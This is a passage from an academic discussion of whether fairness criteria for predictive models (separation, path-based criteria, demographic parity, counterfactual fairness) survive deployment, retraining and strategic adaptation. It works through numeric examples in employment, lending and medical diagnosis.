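These criteria are defined by what would happen under a different decision, whereas counterfactual fairness considers a change in gender. Both criteria survive deployment under Mishler and Dalmasso's assumptions, which hold the joint distribution of A, R and Y⁰ fixed. The proof follows immediately, but the result depends on that distribution staying fixed in practice.

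A better reason to prefer these criteria applies even before deployment. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get tutors, and every tutored student passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor flags some boys who got a tutor and passed. This gives it a higher false positive rate for boys, but it would be wrong to call it unfair to them.

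Enforcing ordinary separation in such a case can do harm. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, simulate a school district that already gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who need one and 40% of the majority students who do. Their predictor satisfies separation: it flags 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass, in both groups. If tutoring always works, the minority students in need consist of 40% who had no tutor and failed, and 60% who had one and passed. The predictor therefore flags

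0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38%

of them, compared with 52% in the majority. If the district now gives tutors to exactly the students the model flags, the share of minority students in need who get one drops from 60% to 38%, while in the majority it rises from 40% to 52%. The minority loses out because the district used to help it more, which made its students look less needy in the records.

Coston and colleagues found the same problem in simulated data where both groups had the same risk without treatment, but 71% of one group and 40% of the other received treatment. The original model had equal counterfactual error rates and a two-point gap in the observed false negative rate. A standard method for equalising the observed rates closed that gap but opened one of six points in the counterfactual rate, to the disadvantage of the group that had received less treatment. (These rates use the average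 score rather than a cut-off.)

Nobody observes Y⁰ for people who received the intervention. To estimate it, Coston and colleagues assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and Y⁰, and that everyone had some chance of not receiving the intervention. Nobody can confirm the first assumption from the data. It resembles the assumption that Kruskal questioned in the Berkeley case, but it concerns the decision's effect on the outcome rather than gender's effect on the decision.

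Call workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to investigate a family. In data from more than 30,000 calls, a conventional model, trained on what happened after past decisions, underestimated the risk in cases where an investigation had helped. If the county investigated the half of cases that each model ranked riskiest, the conventional model would miss nearly half of those in which social workers later removed the child from home. A model that estimated the risk without an investigation would miss 27%.

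Potential outcomes can also change. If the employment service trains many more people and they take jobs that others would have got, an untrained client's prospects get worse. This changes Y⁰, so a predictor that satisfied the counterfactual criteria before deployment may fail them afterwards.

### When the outcome causes the features

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion about separation. They consider a model that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays. The disease Y and the patient's sex A both affect the image X, so the outcome is a cause of the features rather than an effect of them. They then let the association between sex and pneumonia change while keeping the way pneumonia appears on X-rays of each sex the same.

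Under such a shift, a model that satisfies separation has the same average loss in every population. Separation makes the average loss equal for men and women with pneumonia, and equal for men and women without it. Changing the mix of sexes within either group therefore doesn't change the overall average, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia stays the same.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) proves a related equivalence for yes-or-no predictions. A classifier satisfies separation if and only if its overall error rates stay constant no matter how the mix of groups changes among people with the same outcome. For example, if a model misses 10% of men with pneumonia and 30% of women with it, its overall miss rate can be anything from 10% to 30%, depending on the share of pneumonia patients who are women.

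Separation also still holds after this kind of shift, but demographic parity doesn't. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, whatever their sex. If 30% of men and 30% of women have pneumonia, the model flags 31% of each. If the pneumonia rates change to 20% for men and 40% for women, the model flags 24% of men and 38% of women, with the same error rates as before.

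Makar and D'Amour tested their argument on 21,232 X-ray studies. They selected the training data so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men, then tested the models in populations with other proportions. An ordinary neural network did best when the proportions matched the training data, but quickly got worse as they moved away from it, because it had learned to use sex as a shortcut. A network trained to avoid this shortcut came closer to separation. It did worse than the ordinary network on the original proportions, but better on those that differed most from them.

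The two papers disagree about separation because they hold different things fixed. Mishler and Dalmasso fix the people and their potential outcomes, and let decisions change the outcome. Makar and D'Amour let the outcome's frequency in each group change, but assume that it shows up in the features in the same way. Makar and D'Amour's result doesn't apply to the employment service, where education and employment history come before long-term unemployment and help to cause it. They say that the relationship between fairness and robustness is substantially different in such settings. Their result applies better to diagnosis, since reading an X-ray can't change whether the patient had pneumonia when it was taken. If better treatment later makes pneumonia rarer among women who return to the hospital, but it looks the same on their X-rays, a model that satisfied separation will continue to do so.

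## The argument that a path criterion survives deployment

Separation and sufficiency can fail after deployment because they involve the outcome Y, which changes when decisions change. Unresolved discrimination depends only on the paths from the sensitive attribute A to the prediction R. Decisions come after R, so one might expect deployment not to change a verdict based on those paths.

Zezulka and Genin (2023) write in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* that if causal fairness means that every path from A to R is "appropriately mediated", then it is "safe from performative effects so long as the qualitative causal structure upstream" of R remains constant. They repeat the sentence word for word in their 2024 paper, and neither paper gives a proof. The claim is true of Definition 1 but false of the standard that Kilbertus and colleagues actually enforce when they correct a predictor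 by cancellation.

### A proof

The following proof is in neither paper. Kilbertus and colleagues model R as a node without children, whose direct causes are the model's inputs. Deployment adds the arrow R → D, because caseworkers now see the score before they decide. Zezulka and Genin call this a structural intervention because it adds an arrow rather than fixing a variable's value, as do(X = x) does.

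Every arrow on a directed path from A to R points either to R or to a variable upstream of R. The set of these paths can therefore change only if R, or some variable upstream of it, gains or loses a direct cause.

The arrow R → D gives D a new direct cause and leaves every other variable's direct causes unchanged. D cannot be upstream of R, because the new arrow would then complete a cycle, and causal graphs have no cycles. So the paths from A to R are the same before and after deployment. Provided that nobody relabels a variable, the same resolving variables block the same paths, and the verdict is the same.

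Other changes downstream of R make no difference either. In Zezulka's *Fairness After Intervention* (2023), the score informs the decision and also affects the outcome directly. The extra arrow R → Y makes no difference for the same reason that R → D makes none.

A model that exhibits unresolved discrimination before deployment still exhibits it afterwards, however wisely caseworkers use its scores. The proof also applies to potential proxy discrimination, and to counterfactual fairness if the developer achieves it by building a predictor that is not a descendant of A. All of these are properties of the arrows that lead to R.

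"Upstream" has to include the arrows into R itself. Otherwise, a developer could add gender to the model's inputs without changing anything upstream, and the claim would be false. The verdict can hold even if the structure changes. For example, if gender starts to influence education, there is still no unresolved discrimination as long as education counts as resolving.

The claim is informative because the arrow that deployment is meant to add is not among the arrows that the verdict depends on. One could still object that it is close to a tautology, since a verdict that depends only on certain arrows will not change if those arrows don't. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025), use "micro-performativity" for outcome performativity, in which a prediction about a person influences that person's own outcome. They use "macro-performativity" for a model's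 diffuse effects on a whole population, as when people open new lines of credit to improve their credit scores. The proof shows that micro-performativity cannot change the verdict on the current score. With macro-performativity, people may change the features that the model uses, so one has to check whether the upstream arrows are still the same.

### Deployment as a switch

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, provide a model that makes "stable upstream" precise. They add a switch S, which is 0 before deployment and 1 afterwards. With θ for the prediction model's parameters, N for hidden common causes of features and outcome, and N_X and N_Y for independent noise, their equations are

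X = f(N, N_X), R = r(X, θ),

Y = g₀(X, N, N_Y) if S = 0, Y = g₁(X, R, N, N_Y) if S = 1.

The switch appears only in the equation for the outcome Y. If the score R affects Y only through a decision D, one can write the path as R → D → Y, and the switch then appears only in the equation for D.

Their model has no sensitive attribute A, but one can add it as a cause of X or as one of the features. Deploying the system then changes no arrow upstream of R and no coefficient, and for a given θ it doesn't change the distribution of features and scores. This is much more stability than Zezulka and Genin's claim requires. The hidden causes N make it hard to estimate the system's effect on outcomes, but they don't matter for the path criterion because they don't lie on a directed path from A to R.

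Boeken and colleagues assume that one person's prediction does not affect another person's features or outcome. They also assume that θ stays fixed within each period, although developers may choose it using data from earlier periods.

The research that Kehrenberg and colleagues survey mostly describes deployment by the distribution map alone. Such a map can show that the features will change, but not which equation changed or whether an arrow appeared, so it is not enough to determine whether a path criterion still holds.

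Boeken and colleagues illustrate their model with a system that warns of high risk. Each person has a feature X between 0 and 1, and the risk of a bad outcome rises with X, passing one half at X = 0.5. If the system's score exceeds one half, someone takes an action that prevents the bad outcome.

In the first period there is no system, and about half of all people have the bad outcome. In the second period, a system trained on data from the first warns about everyone with X above 0.5, and the rate falls to about 1 in 33. The developers then retrain the system on the data from the second period. In those data, people with a high X never have the bad outcome, because the warnings worked. The new model therefore rates them as safe, nobody acts, and the rate rises again. Boeken and colleagues estimate the effect of the first deployment at −0.47 and that of the retraining at +0.47. (The risk formula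 they print would give a rate of 22% in the second period, so they presumably simulated a steeper rise in risk. The retrained model fails for the same reason either way.)

Suppose X is a feature free of unresolved discrimination, such as an applicant's language skills when the job requires the language. Both the useful model and the useless one are functions of X alone, so both meet the path criterion. The system therefore still meets the criterion after a retraining that undoes everything it achieved.

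### When a refitted model keeps its verdict

The proof treats R as a fixed formula, but in practice developers refit their models. They can refit the coefficients freely without violating the path criterion if no input exhibits unresolved discrimination, because then no function of the inputs does either. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) makes a similar point about a strict version of counterfactual fairness. To preserve it when the population changes, a developer can select features that are not descendants of A, then train the model without any fairness constraint.

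The danger arises when the developer lets an algorithm select the inputs from a longer list. In the lending example of Mishler and Dalmasso, the score used only income, because sex made no difference to home ownership among people with the same income. Once loan officers began to favour low-income applicants in group 1, sex did make a difference, though the applicants themselves had not changed. If the lender now refits the score with sex on the list, the algorithm will select sex because it helps predict home ownership. Assuming that income is a resolving variable, the old score met the path criterion, but the new one does not, because it has a direct arrow from sex to the score. Taking sex off the list is not enough if the list includes other features that sex influences in an unacceptable way, since those may have become predictive for the same reason.

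To address the problem of useless retraining, Boeken and colleagues propose predicting the outcome that would occur if the system were not deployed, which helps here too. The developer then needs to know what people would have decided without seeing the score. A hospital, for example, could ask doctors which treatment they intend to give before showing them the prediction. The developer uses the current data to estimate the outcome for each combination of features and decision, then averages these estimates over the intended decisions.

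In the lending example, the new approval policy doesn't change low-income applicants' chances of becoming homeowners with a loan or without one, and neither chance depends on sex. If loan officers would still have approved 30% of these applicants among both men and women without the score, the prediction is the original 0.453 for both. Sex no longer improves the prediction, so the algorithm doesn't need to use it. Like the estimates of Coston and colleagues, the method works only if the records include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome.

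Retraining does not always go as badly as in the three-period example. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that repeated retraining converges, with suitable regularisation, if what the model predicts has at least some component that the model doesn't influence, even if its influence on the rest is very large. But the path criterion concerns which inputs have a coefficient at all, and retraining can converge to a model that has one for gender.

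Retraining also creates a causal link between different people, since the gender of earlier clients influences the data, the data influence θ, and θ influences the scores of later clients. This link does not violate Definition 1 if we read the definition, as seems natural, as a condition on how a person's own gender affects that person's score.

### Same arrows, same mechanisms, same distribution

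To say that everything upstream of R is "stable" can mean that it has

- the same arrows, so that R and every variable upstream of it have the same direct causes as before,
- the same mechanisms, so that the equations, coefficients and noise are also unchanged, or
- the same distribution, so that A and the features have the same joint distribution as before.

Wang, Lyle and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *Provable Guarantees on the Robustness of Decision Rules to Causal Interventions*, distinguish parametric interventions, which change mechanisms but keep the arrows, from structural interventions, which change the arrows themselves. In their example, an insurer offers a discount to drivers who have taken a driving class. More risk-seeking drivers then take the class to get the discount. Risk aversion still influences who takes the class, so the arrow remains, but its strength has changed.

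If all mechanisms stay the same, including the one that determines the share of each group, so do the arrows and the distribution. But the distribution can stay the same while the arrows change. In the earlier example, the score is based on distance from available jobs. The region people grew up in influences both their religion and that distance, but religion doesn't influence the score. Suppose the influence of region fades while landlords near the jobs start turning away members of a religious minority, just enough to keep the statistical association the same. The records look the same as before, but there is now a path from religion through distance to the score.

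Zezulka and Genin (2024) assume more stability for their theorem than for their claim about causal fairness. The theorem, which predicts the gender gap in long-term unemployment after deployment, assumes that the joint distribution of A and X does not change. They admit that this is strictly speaking false, because caseworkers' decisions affect people who find work and later become unemployed again. They hope the error is small, since far more people are employed than unemployed. The claim about causal fairness requires only that the arrows in the causal graph stay the same, so one can reject the theorem's assumption and still accept the claim.

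The table lists conditions under which a fixed model keeps its status. The last column covers a deployment that changes only decisions and their outcomes.

| Criterion | What has to stay the same | Survives a change in decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|
| No unresolved discrimination | arrows leading to R, and the labels | yes |
| Path-specific effect of zero on average | mechanisms and, outside linear models, usually the distribution | yes |
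| Demographic parity | distribution of the inputs within each group | yes |
| Individual fairness | the measure of similarity | yes |
| Separation | distribution of the inputs among people with the same A and Y | not in general |
| Sufficiency | each group's outcome rate at each score | not in general |

The conditions for parity and separation come from *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022). The condition for parity does not involve the size of the groups. In an example by Taturyan and colleagues, a model gives a positive prediction to 80% of one group and 40% of the other. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%, but the gap between the groups stays at 40 points.

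Deployment breaks the condition for separation because the group of people who found work now includes clients with high-risk features who found it thanks to training.

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar scores. Formally, the difference between two people's scores may be at most a constant times the distance between them on a measure of similarity chosen for the task. Taturyan and colleagues use a version that applies to every possible pair of people, so it doesn't matter who registers with the service. Zezulka and Genin therefore consider individual fairness safe under deployment as long as the measure doesn't change. The measure plays much the same role as the labels in the path criterion. Deployment doesn't directly change either, but people may have reason to revise them, for instance if a year of work experience stops being a good sign of skill.

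A path-specific effect is an average over people, so it can change even if every mechanism stays the same. The startup in Plečko and Bareinboim's example disfavours young women and older men by 20 percentage points each, which averages out to zero when half the applicants are young. If 60% are young, the average direct effect of being a woman becomes

0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 20 = −4 points,

although the startup treats each applicant exactly as before.

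### A cancelled effect can return

In a linear model the mix of applicants does not matter, but the coefficients do. Take the employer who scores natives (A = 1) and immigrants (A = 0) using language skills E, which are a resolving variable, and work experience X. The corrected score was

R = −0.4A + 0.3E + 0.4X.

Natives have one more year of experience than immigrants with the same language skills, which adds 1 × 0.4 to their score, and the coefficient of −0.4 on A cancels it. Suppose that other employers' preference for natives grows and the difference rises to 1.5 years. The unresolved effect is now

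−0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

An unresolved effect has appeared even though every arrow in the graph is unchanged. This counterexample follows directly from the linear method, but it is not in the papers by Kilbertus and colleagues or by Zezulka and Genin.

This example does not refute Zezulka and Genin's claim if Definition 1 is read literally. A cancelled path is still a path, so the corrected score exhibits unresolved discrimination both before and after the change. But the employer made the correction to meet a different standard, that being a native should affect the score only through language skills. The corrected score met this standard before the change but fails it afterwards. Anyone who relies on the claim therefore has to say whether a model passes because the objectionable paths are absent or because their effects add up to zero.

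If there is no unblocked path, the unresolved effect is zero whatever the coefficients are. If there are unblocked paths whose effects cancel, it is zero only when the coefficients satisfy a particular equation, and almost any change to one of them violates that equation. If the employer uses only E, the only path from A to R is A → E → R, and E blocks it no matter how strongly being a native affects language skills or how much weight they have in the score.

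A correction may still be tolerable when it no longer cancels the effect exactly. With the original coefficient of 0.2 on A, the unresolved effect would have grown from 0.6 to 0.8, whereas the corrected score is off by only 0.2. The corrected score becomes worse than the original if the natives' advantage in experience shrinks to less than a quarter of a year, because it then penalises natives for an advantage they hardly have.

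Wang and colleagues suggest judging such risks before deployment by specifying a set of plausible changes to the causal model and computing bounds on the worst case. If the difference in experience could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 years, the unresolved effect of the corrected score lies between −0.2 and 0.2. For the score based on E alone, the effect is zero across the whole range.

### Compared with demographic parity

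Under Mishler and Dalmasso's assumptions, demographic parity survives deployment just as the path criterion does, since neither involves decisions or outcomes. Zezulka and Genin emphasise that decisions change because of the score. This is therefore a reason to prefer the path criterion to separation or sufficiency, but not to prefer it to demographic parity. A change in the size of the groups does not affect either criterion. If R depends only on features with no causal connection to A, either through a directed path or a common cause, parity also follows from the arrows alone and is as robust as the path criterion.

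The path criterion is more robust than parity to changes in the strength of an influence. In the employer's case, the score E − 2A satisfies parity because natives are on average two language levels ahead and the score deducts two points from them. If language courses reduce the lead to 1.5 levels, natives score half a point lower on average and parity fails. A score based on E alone meets the path criterion both before and after the courses, although it satisfies parity at neither point.

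A model that satisfies parity because the group differences in its inputs offset each other may also lose parity when refitting changes its coefficients, so the developer has to impose the constraint again each time. If the inputs are free of unresolved discrimination, the developer can refit the model as often as necessary without repeating this step.

Parity can also survive a change that the path criterion does not. When landlords began to discriminate but the association between religion and distance stayed the same, the score acquired an unresolved path even though the gap in scores between religious groups did not change. Most people would want a fairness criterion to detect this change, so parity's greater stability is a defect here.

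The path criterion's stability has a similar drawback. With R = 0.5E, natives score one point higher than immigrants on average. If the natives' lead on the language test doubled to four levels, the score gap would double too, and the employer's score would still meet the criterion.

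## How deployment can change what lies upstream

The proof that deployment cannot change the result of the path criterion covers only a person's first score. When clients of the employment service lose another job and return, what the service did the first time is upstream of their second score.

### Two rounds instead of one

We number each variable by round so that one graph can show both rounds. The first score R₁ influences the decision D₁, which changes the person's features, and the new features X₂ go into the second score R₂. The graph therefore contains the path R₁ → D₁ → X₂ → R₂.

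*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) uses a graph of this kind for rejected job applicants who receive advice on how to improve their chances. Every feature appears twice, before and after the applicant acts on the advice. An extra node for the action connects the two halves, and the action depends on the model because the model determines who gets advice. The graph has no sensitive attribute, but we can add one and ask when R₂ exhibits unresolved discrimination although R₁ did not. The answer below is our own derivation.

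If a directed path from A to R₂ runs through R₁, the part up to R₁ is a directed path from A to R₁. Since R₁ exhibits no unresolved discrimination, that part contains a resolving variable, which blocks the whole path whatever happens after R₁. So R₂ can exhibit unresolved discrimination only through a path that bypasses R₁. With more rounds, the same argument applies to the first score on each path, provided that all earlier scores were free of unresolved discrimination and no variable has lost its "resolving" label.

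This condition is weaker than Zezulka and Genin's, which the arrow D₁ → X₂ already violates for the second score. The verdict can still hold under such feedback as long as every path from A that bypasses the earlier scores is blocked.

A caseworker who reacts to gender creates a path from gender to later scores. Suppose the score depends on language skills, which count as resolving, and on the number of completed training courses. The courses are new, so nobody has completed one in the first round. Caseworkers then offer courses to men with low scores but not to mothers, who they assume will have no time for them. This creates the path A → D₁ → X₂ → R₂, which runs from gender (A) through the caseworker's decision (D₁) and the number of completed courses (X₂) to the second score (R₂). No resolving variable blocks this path, so the second score now exhibits unresolved discrimination even though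 the formula has not changed.

If caseworkers had already been offering the courses this way for years, the same kind of path would have led into R₁, and the model would have failed before deployment. Deployment opens a new path when it introduces a new decision or changes how people make an old one. The loan officers in Mishler and Dalmasso's example changed how they made an old decision when they began to favour low-income applicants of one sex.

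### When one group can adapt more cheaply

A path from A can also bypass the earlier scores without any caseworker, if people change their own features in response to the model and one group finds this easier. In an invented example, an employer scores applicants by the number of online certificates they hold, Z, with R = 0.5Z. At first, Z is unrelated to A, which is 1 for natives and 0 for immigrants. No directed path leads from A to R, so the score meets the criterion even without any resolving variables, and it also satisfies demographic parity.

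Applicants then learn about the formula. Each of them chooses a new number of certificates Z′ to maximise

0.5Z′ − (k/2)(Z′ − Z)²,

which is the score minus the cost of the extra certificates. The best choice is Z′ = Z + 0.5/k. Suppose natives can claim a grant towards course fees, so that k is 0.25 for them and 0.5 for immigrants. Natives then add two certificates and immigrants add one, which gives

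Z′ = Z + 1 + A.

An arrow now runs from A to the feature, and natives score half a point higher on average. The path A → Z′ → R contains no resolving variable, so the employer's score exhibits unresolved discrimination, even though the same formula passed before.

The example does not contradict Zezulka and Genin, because the structure upstream of R has changed. But the deployment itself caused that change, and the records from before deployment would not have shown that natives would find the courses easier. If the job requires the language and natives found the courses easier only because they speak it better, the path would run through a resolving variable and the score would still meet the criterion.

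Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, works out how a cutoff affects groups that face different costs of improving their records. An agency offers a credit-building programme to everyone whose predicted benefit is at least k. Applicants can improve their credit records without changing how much the programme would help them, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. Each group can therefore make up a shortfall of up to a certain size, which depends on its costs, and its effective cutoff is k minus that amount.

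In Bong's example, one group can make up a shortfall of up to 0.90 and the other only 0.35. An agency that wants to keep out everyone the programme would harm must announce a cutoff of 0.90. The effective cutoff is then 0 for the first group and 0.55 for the second, so members of the second group with a benefit between 0 and 0.55 miss a programme that would have helped them. Announcing 0.90 to the first group and 0.35 to the second would solve the problem, but the rule would then depend directly on group membership, which the path criterion forbids unless group membership is itself an acceptable ground for the decision.

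Penn and Patty cite a 2019 model by Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan for the earlier idea that a rule can ignore group membership and still have unequal effects because one group finds it harder to adapt. Strategic adaptation is also a central case in research on performative prediction. The first of three guiding examples in the survey by Kehrenberg and colleagues includes bank customers who change their payment patterns. The survey considers this problem harder to fix than the effect of interest rates on default. A claim that holds only while the upstream structure is constant therefore does not cover strategic adaptation.

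Some adaptation does not threaten the criterion. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) assumes a linear score and the same quadratic costs for everyone. Everyone then makes the same change, so no arrow from A appears. A response can also spread in this model, because changing one feature changes the features it causes. For example, the employer may score applicants on language skills and work experience, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4. If each language level also brings half a year of experience, gaining a level raises the score by 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Even if the employer dropped language from the formula, applicants would still gain 0.2 for each level. So if one group can learn the language more easily, the groups will also come to differ in experience.

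It also matters whether people improve or merely look better. König and colleagues compare two options for a rejected software engineer, earning a master's degree or increasing their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree teaches skills that the job needs. GitHub activity is normally a sign of skill, but tools can generate it automatically. If many applicants use these tools, a retrained model will stop relying on GitHub activity, and those who followed advice to increase it may be rejected again. Suppose an employer had labelled GitHub activity as resolving because it reflects skill. Once applicants fake it, that reason no longer holds, but the label and therefore the verdict stay the same until someone revises the label.

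Publishing a fairness rule can make the effects of adaptation worse. Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Fairness Awareness*, build on an earlier result called fairness reversal, in which a model trained to treat groups equally ends up with a larger gap between them than an unconstrained model once people have adapted to it. But they also argue that hiding the rule causes more qualified people to be rejected and applicants to waste effort. As a compromise, they propose publishing a list of possible rules without saying which one is in force. They report smaller gaps in experiments, but they also prove that applicants eventually work out the true rule, and it is not obvious why the benefit of secrecy should last after that. An institution that publishes its causal graph and labels so that others can check them would face the same dilemma, since applicants can also use them to see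 which features are worth changing.

### Five kinds of feedback

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and identifies five kinds of feedback, distinguished by the part of the system that a decision changes. We added the last column of the table, which applies the two-round argument to each kind.

| Feedback loop | What the decision changes | Can it open a path from A to a later score? |
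|---|---|---|
| Sampling | who applies or registers | no, but it changes whom the score is about |
| Individual | people's actual skills or circumstances | yes, if A affects the change by another route than earlier scores |
| Feature | what the records show about them | yes, on the same condition |
| Outcome | whether the predicted event happens | only if the outcome becomes a later feature |
| Model | which cases the next model learns from | yes, if retraining adds an input that A influences |

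In the papers Pagan and colleagues reviewed, strategic behaviour occurs only in the individual and feature loops. It belongs to the individual loop if students respond to an admission rule by learning more, and to the feature loop if they only get better at the test. Pagan and colleagues note that many papers do not distinguish the two.

Feedback can also remove a causal path. In one simulation, a platform recommends a video to two groups with the same average interest in it. The platform initially underestimates the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produces accurate new data on what people click, and after 50,000 steps the error has almost disappeared. Group membership at first affects the recorded feature through a path that doesn't involve actual interest, and the feedback removes this influence. A model that fails the path criterion at launch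 could therefore meet it later without a change to its formula.

### A gap that grows while the criterion holds

Even if no new path appears, deployment can strengthen the influence along an old one. Let E be the language skills of natives and immigrants, which the employer treats as a resolving variable, and let natives be two levels ahead at the start. The score is R = 0.5E, and after each round

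E next = E + cR.

If c is 0.4, people with high scores learn more, for example because they get jobs in which they practise the language, and the gap grows by a fifth per round. If c is −0.4, people with low scores learn more, as when a service gives them more language lessons, and the gap shrinks by a fifth per round. Everybody may also gain the same fixed amount in each round, which does not affect the gap.

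| After round | Gap with c = 0.4 | Gap with c = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3.46 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 0.66 |

This example is our own. The score meets the criterion in every round of both columns, because every path from A to a later score passes through the initial language skills. An auditor who checks only for unresolved discrimination would rate the two systems the same, even though the natives' lead is over seven times as large in one as in the other. Both systems violate demographic parity, but the size of the violation would distinguish them, since the gap in scores rises from 1 to 2.49 in one and falls from 1 to 0.33 in the other.

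Pagan and colleagues simulate something similar in another version of their platform, where recommendations change people's interests. The groups start with an average interest of 0.7 and 0.3, and the platform recommends the video mostly to people who already like it. The gap between the groups widens, even though the recommender does not use group membership.

After five rounds with c = 0.4, about 60% of the natives' lead exists only because of the employer's scores, so it is debatable whether E still deserves its label. One can argue that it does, because the job still requires the language and an employer may hire people for what they can do without asking how they learned it. But a difference is harder to accept when the employer created it. I think this objection is strong when the same institution both produces the scores and controls access to the jobs or courses where people learn.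 It is much weaker when a small employer uses a test that the rest of the labour market ignores.

Removing the label from later values of E would not change the verdict, because the initial language skills E₁ would still block every path. We would like to call the path A → E₁ → E₂ → R₂ acceptable, because people keep the skills they had, but not the path A → E₁ → R₁ → E₂ → R₂. The definition of unresolved discrimination cannot distinguish the two, because it labels variables and E₁ lies on both paths. In this linear example, we can at least calculate that the score accounts for 0.4 of the gap of 2.4 after the first round. In general, it is also difficult to measure the effect along the second path separately, because E₁ is a recanting witness.

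### Path-specific effects over several rounds

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, answer the question about labels by exempting a feature only if it is both justifiable in the decision and evolves on its own or because of outside factors. A feature that the decisions reshape counts as "relevant", and the influence of A through it counts against the system. Under this rule, language skills would lose their exemption as soon as the employer's scores began to affect them.

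Hu and Zhang draw the decisions and features of several rounds in one graph. To represent deployment, they replace the equation for each decision with the model. They measure the long-term effect by changing A along the paths through relevant features and calculating how much this changes the chance of a favourable decision in the final round. The short-term effect is the effect of A within a single round, along the direct arrow from A to the decision and through features that nobody could justify using.

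The model should be accurate and keep both effects small. But the long-term effect depends on the population after several rounds of the model's decisions, which makes this a problem of performative prediction. Hu and Zhang combine the three aims in a weighted sum. To optimize it, they train a model, simulate the population it would produce, retrain on the simulated data, and repeat until the model stops changing.

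The method was tested on 5,000 simulated bank customers over five rounds. Repaying a loan improved a customer's financial status, and defaulting worsened it. The baselines were an unconstrained model, one with demographic parity, and one with equal opportunity, which requires equal approval rates among people who would repay.

| Model | Accuracy, rounds 1 and 5 | Short-term effect, rounds 1 and 5 | Long-term effect, rounds 1 and 5 |
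|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 91.2%, 91.7% | 0.152, 0.174 | 0.058, 0.340 |
| Demographic parity | 73.5%, 72.5% | 0.212, 0.232 | 0.180, 0.481 |
| Equal opportunity | 82.9%, 81.4% | 0.010, 0.020 | 0.080, 0.352 |
| Long-term constraint | 80.1%, 69.2% | 0.012, 0.002 | 0.040, 0.002 |

The direct influence of A on the equal-opportunity model's decisions stays close to zero, yet the long-term effect more than quadruples. Only the model with the long-term constraint reduces that effect, and by the fifth round it is wrong about almost a third of customers. Results were similar in a test that started from Taiwanese credit card data. After four rounds, the long-term effect was 0.433 for the unconstrained model and 0.003 for the model with the long-term constraint, with accuracies of 81.6% and 68.7%.

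The simulation probably overstates the role of feedback. In each round, one group's financial status rises by 1.0 and the other's by 0.2, whatever the bank decides. Group membership therefore affects finances along a path that bypasses the bank's earlier decisions, and some of the growing gap would likely appear even if the bank treated everyone alike. Hu and Zhang also gave their method the true rule for how customers' finances change. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) object that such methods work only if the causal model is fully known, and they raise the same objection to Zezulka and Genin.

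*Long-Term Fair Decision Making through Deep Generative Models* (2024) continues this line of work with a similar graph. According to Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, it found that removing the long-term effect can conflict with a ban on using the sensitive attribute directly. The language example shows why. With c = 0.4, any score that gives E a positive weight and ignores A widens the gap. Suppose the employer deducts k points from natives, so that R = 0.5E − kA. The next gap is then

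2 + 0.4(1 − k).

Deducting one point gives both groups the same average score, which only stops the gap from growing. To close it in a single round, the employer would have to deduct six points, leaving natives five points behind on average. Hu and Zhang's model keeps both effects small. One way to do that is to give the features less weight, which may be why the model's accuracy falls.

Lear and Zhang measure long-term fairness by how much each group's qualifications improve in total. They split the difference between groups into three parts: the direct effect of the decisions, their delayed effect through later rounds, and a part that comes only from the environment. They separate these parts using a hypothetical policy that never gives anyone the favourable decision. In Hu and Zhang's simulation, the unequal gains of 1.0 and 0.2 would arise even under that policy. This split helps an institution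 decide whether to change its model or look elsewhere for the cause of a gap.

### Equal futures instead of equal scores

Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the requirement of *Counterfactual Fairness* to the outcome instead of the score. After people have responded to the score, their outcome should be the same as if they had belonged to another group. Zuo and colleagues assume that people respond by changing their underlying characteristics, such as knowledge, in the direction that raises the score fastest.

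They first show that a score can be counterfactually fair and still leave the inequality in outcomes unchanged. Let a person's outcome be Y = U + A, where U is knowledge and A is 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the other. (This simplifies an example in the paper.) The score R = U ignores A and is counterfactually fair. Everyone with the same knowledge has the same reason to learn more, so everyone improves by the same amount and the advantaged group stays one point ahead.

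Zuo and colleagues state as a general theorem that no counterfactually fair predictor can give people equal futures if their present outcomes depend on A. The theorem is too strong as stated, because if A affected only people below a certain level of knowledge, and everyone learned enough to pass that level, its effect would disappear. This cannot happen in linear models like the one above.

The proposed solution is to give the disadvantaged group a stronger incentive. The score includes the square of the outcome the person would have had in the other group. In the simplified example, with a suitable step size, this term is ½(U + 1)² for someone in the disadvantaged group and ½U² for someone in the advantaged group. The first rises by U + 1 for each unit of knowledge and the second by U, so the disadvantaged person improves by one point more and both end up at 2U + 1.

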